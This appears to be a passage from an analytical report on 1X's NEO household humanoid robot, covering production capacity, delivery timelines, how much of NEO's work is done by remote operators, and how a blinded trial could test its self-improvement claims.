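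By July, 1X had made hundreds of the new hands and had the capacity to make 10,000 in 2026. That is enough for 5,000 robots, half the number the company has said its factories can produce in a year.

### Robots at work and deliveries to homes

In *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, 1X wrote that its robots were collecting data in its Hayward factory and using the 1X World Model to learn tasks such as stocking parts. This is the closest 1X has come to describing the loop in operation. *NEO Factory* does not state how many robots took part, whether operators helped, or whether a model trained on the recordings performed better.

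In the same post, 1X told customers asking about delivery dates that its own staff still had priority, and that some of the 10,000 NEOs ordered in the first five days would arrive in 2026 and others later. 1X expected to have the capacity to make 10,000 robots a year at first and 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. This is well below an earlier plan, described by Contrary Research, for tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands in 2027.

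1X may not have delivered a NEO to any customer yet. In May, heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gave the end of the year as the date for first deliveries. The robot was still unreleased in early November, although Koetsier described 1X employees using a NEO head with a factory defect to control a television. There appears to be no later report of a customer receiving a NEO. The consumer deployments that Contrary Research mentions probably involved early test users, since the firm last updated its profile in September 2025, before pre-orders opened.

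### How much will operators do?

1X has not published the share of NEO's work that operators do. On its product page, 1X promises that NEO will work "autonomously by default", and the company lists opening doors, fetching items and turning off lights among the things NEO will do from the first day. In October 2025, Børnich hoped to ship a "mostly fully autonomous robot" in 2026, according to Token Runner. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO would not be fully autonomous at first and that operators would control it.

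"Mostly autonomous" could mean several things. Suppose NEO fetches ten items by itself, taking a minute for each, and then folds laundry for an hour under an operator's control. It has done 10 of its 11 jobs autonomously (91%) but worked autonomously for only 10 of 70 minutes (14%).

The operators' share also matters for 1X's claim about self-improvement. If one of 1X's remote Experts folds the laundry for a month and NEO then learns to fold it, NEO has learned from demonstrations, as most robots do. 1X can combine both kinds of data, for example by recording a failed attempt and then an operator's correct one from the same position. But to test whether NEO's own experience is enough, 1X would have to retrain the model at least once without new operator recordings, then compare the old and new versions on the same tasks.

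In 2025, 1X compared policies on the same robot without telling the people running the test which policy was which. A similar comparison would work here if it were large enough. 1X would need about 160 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 30% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level.
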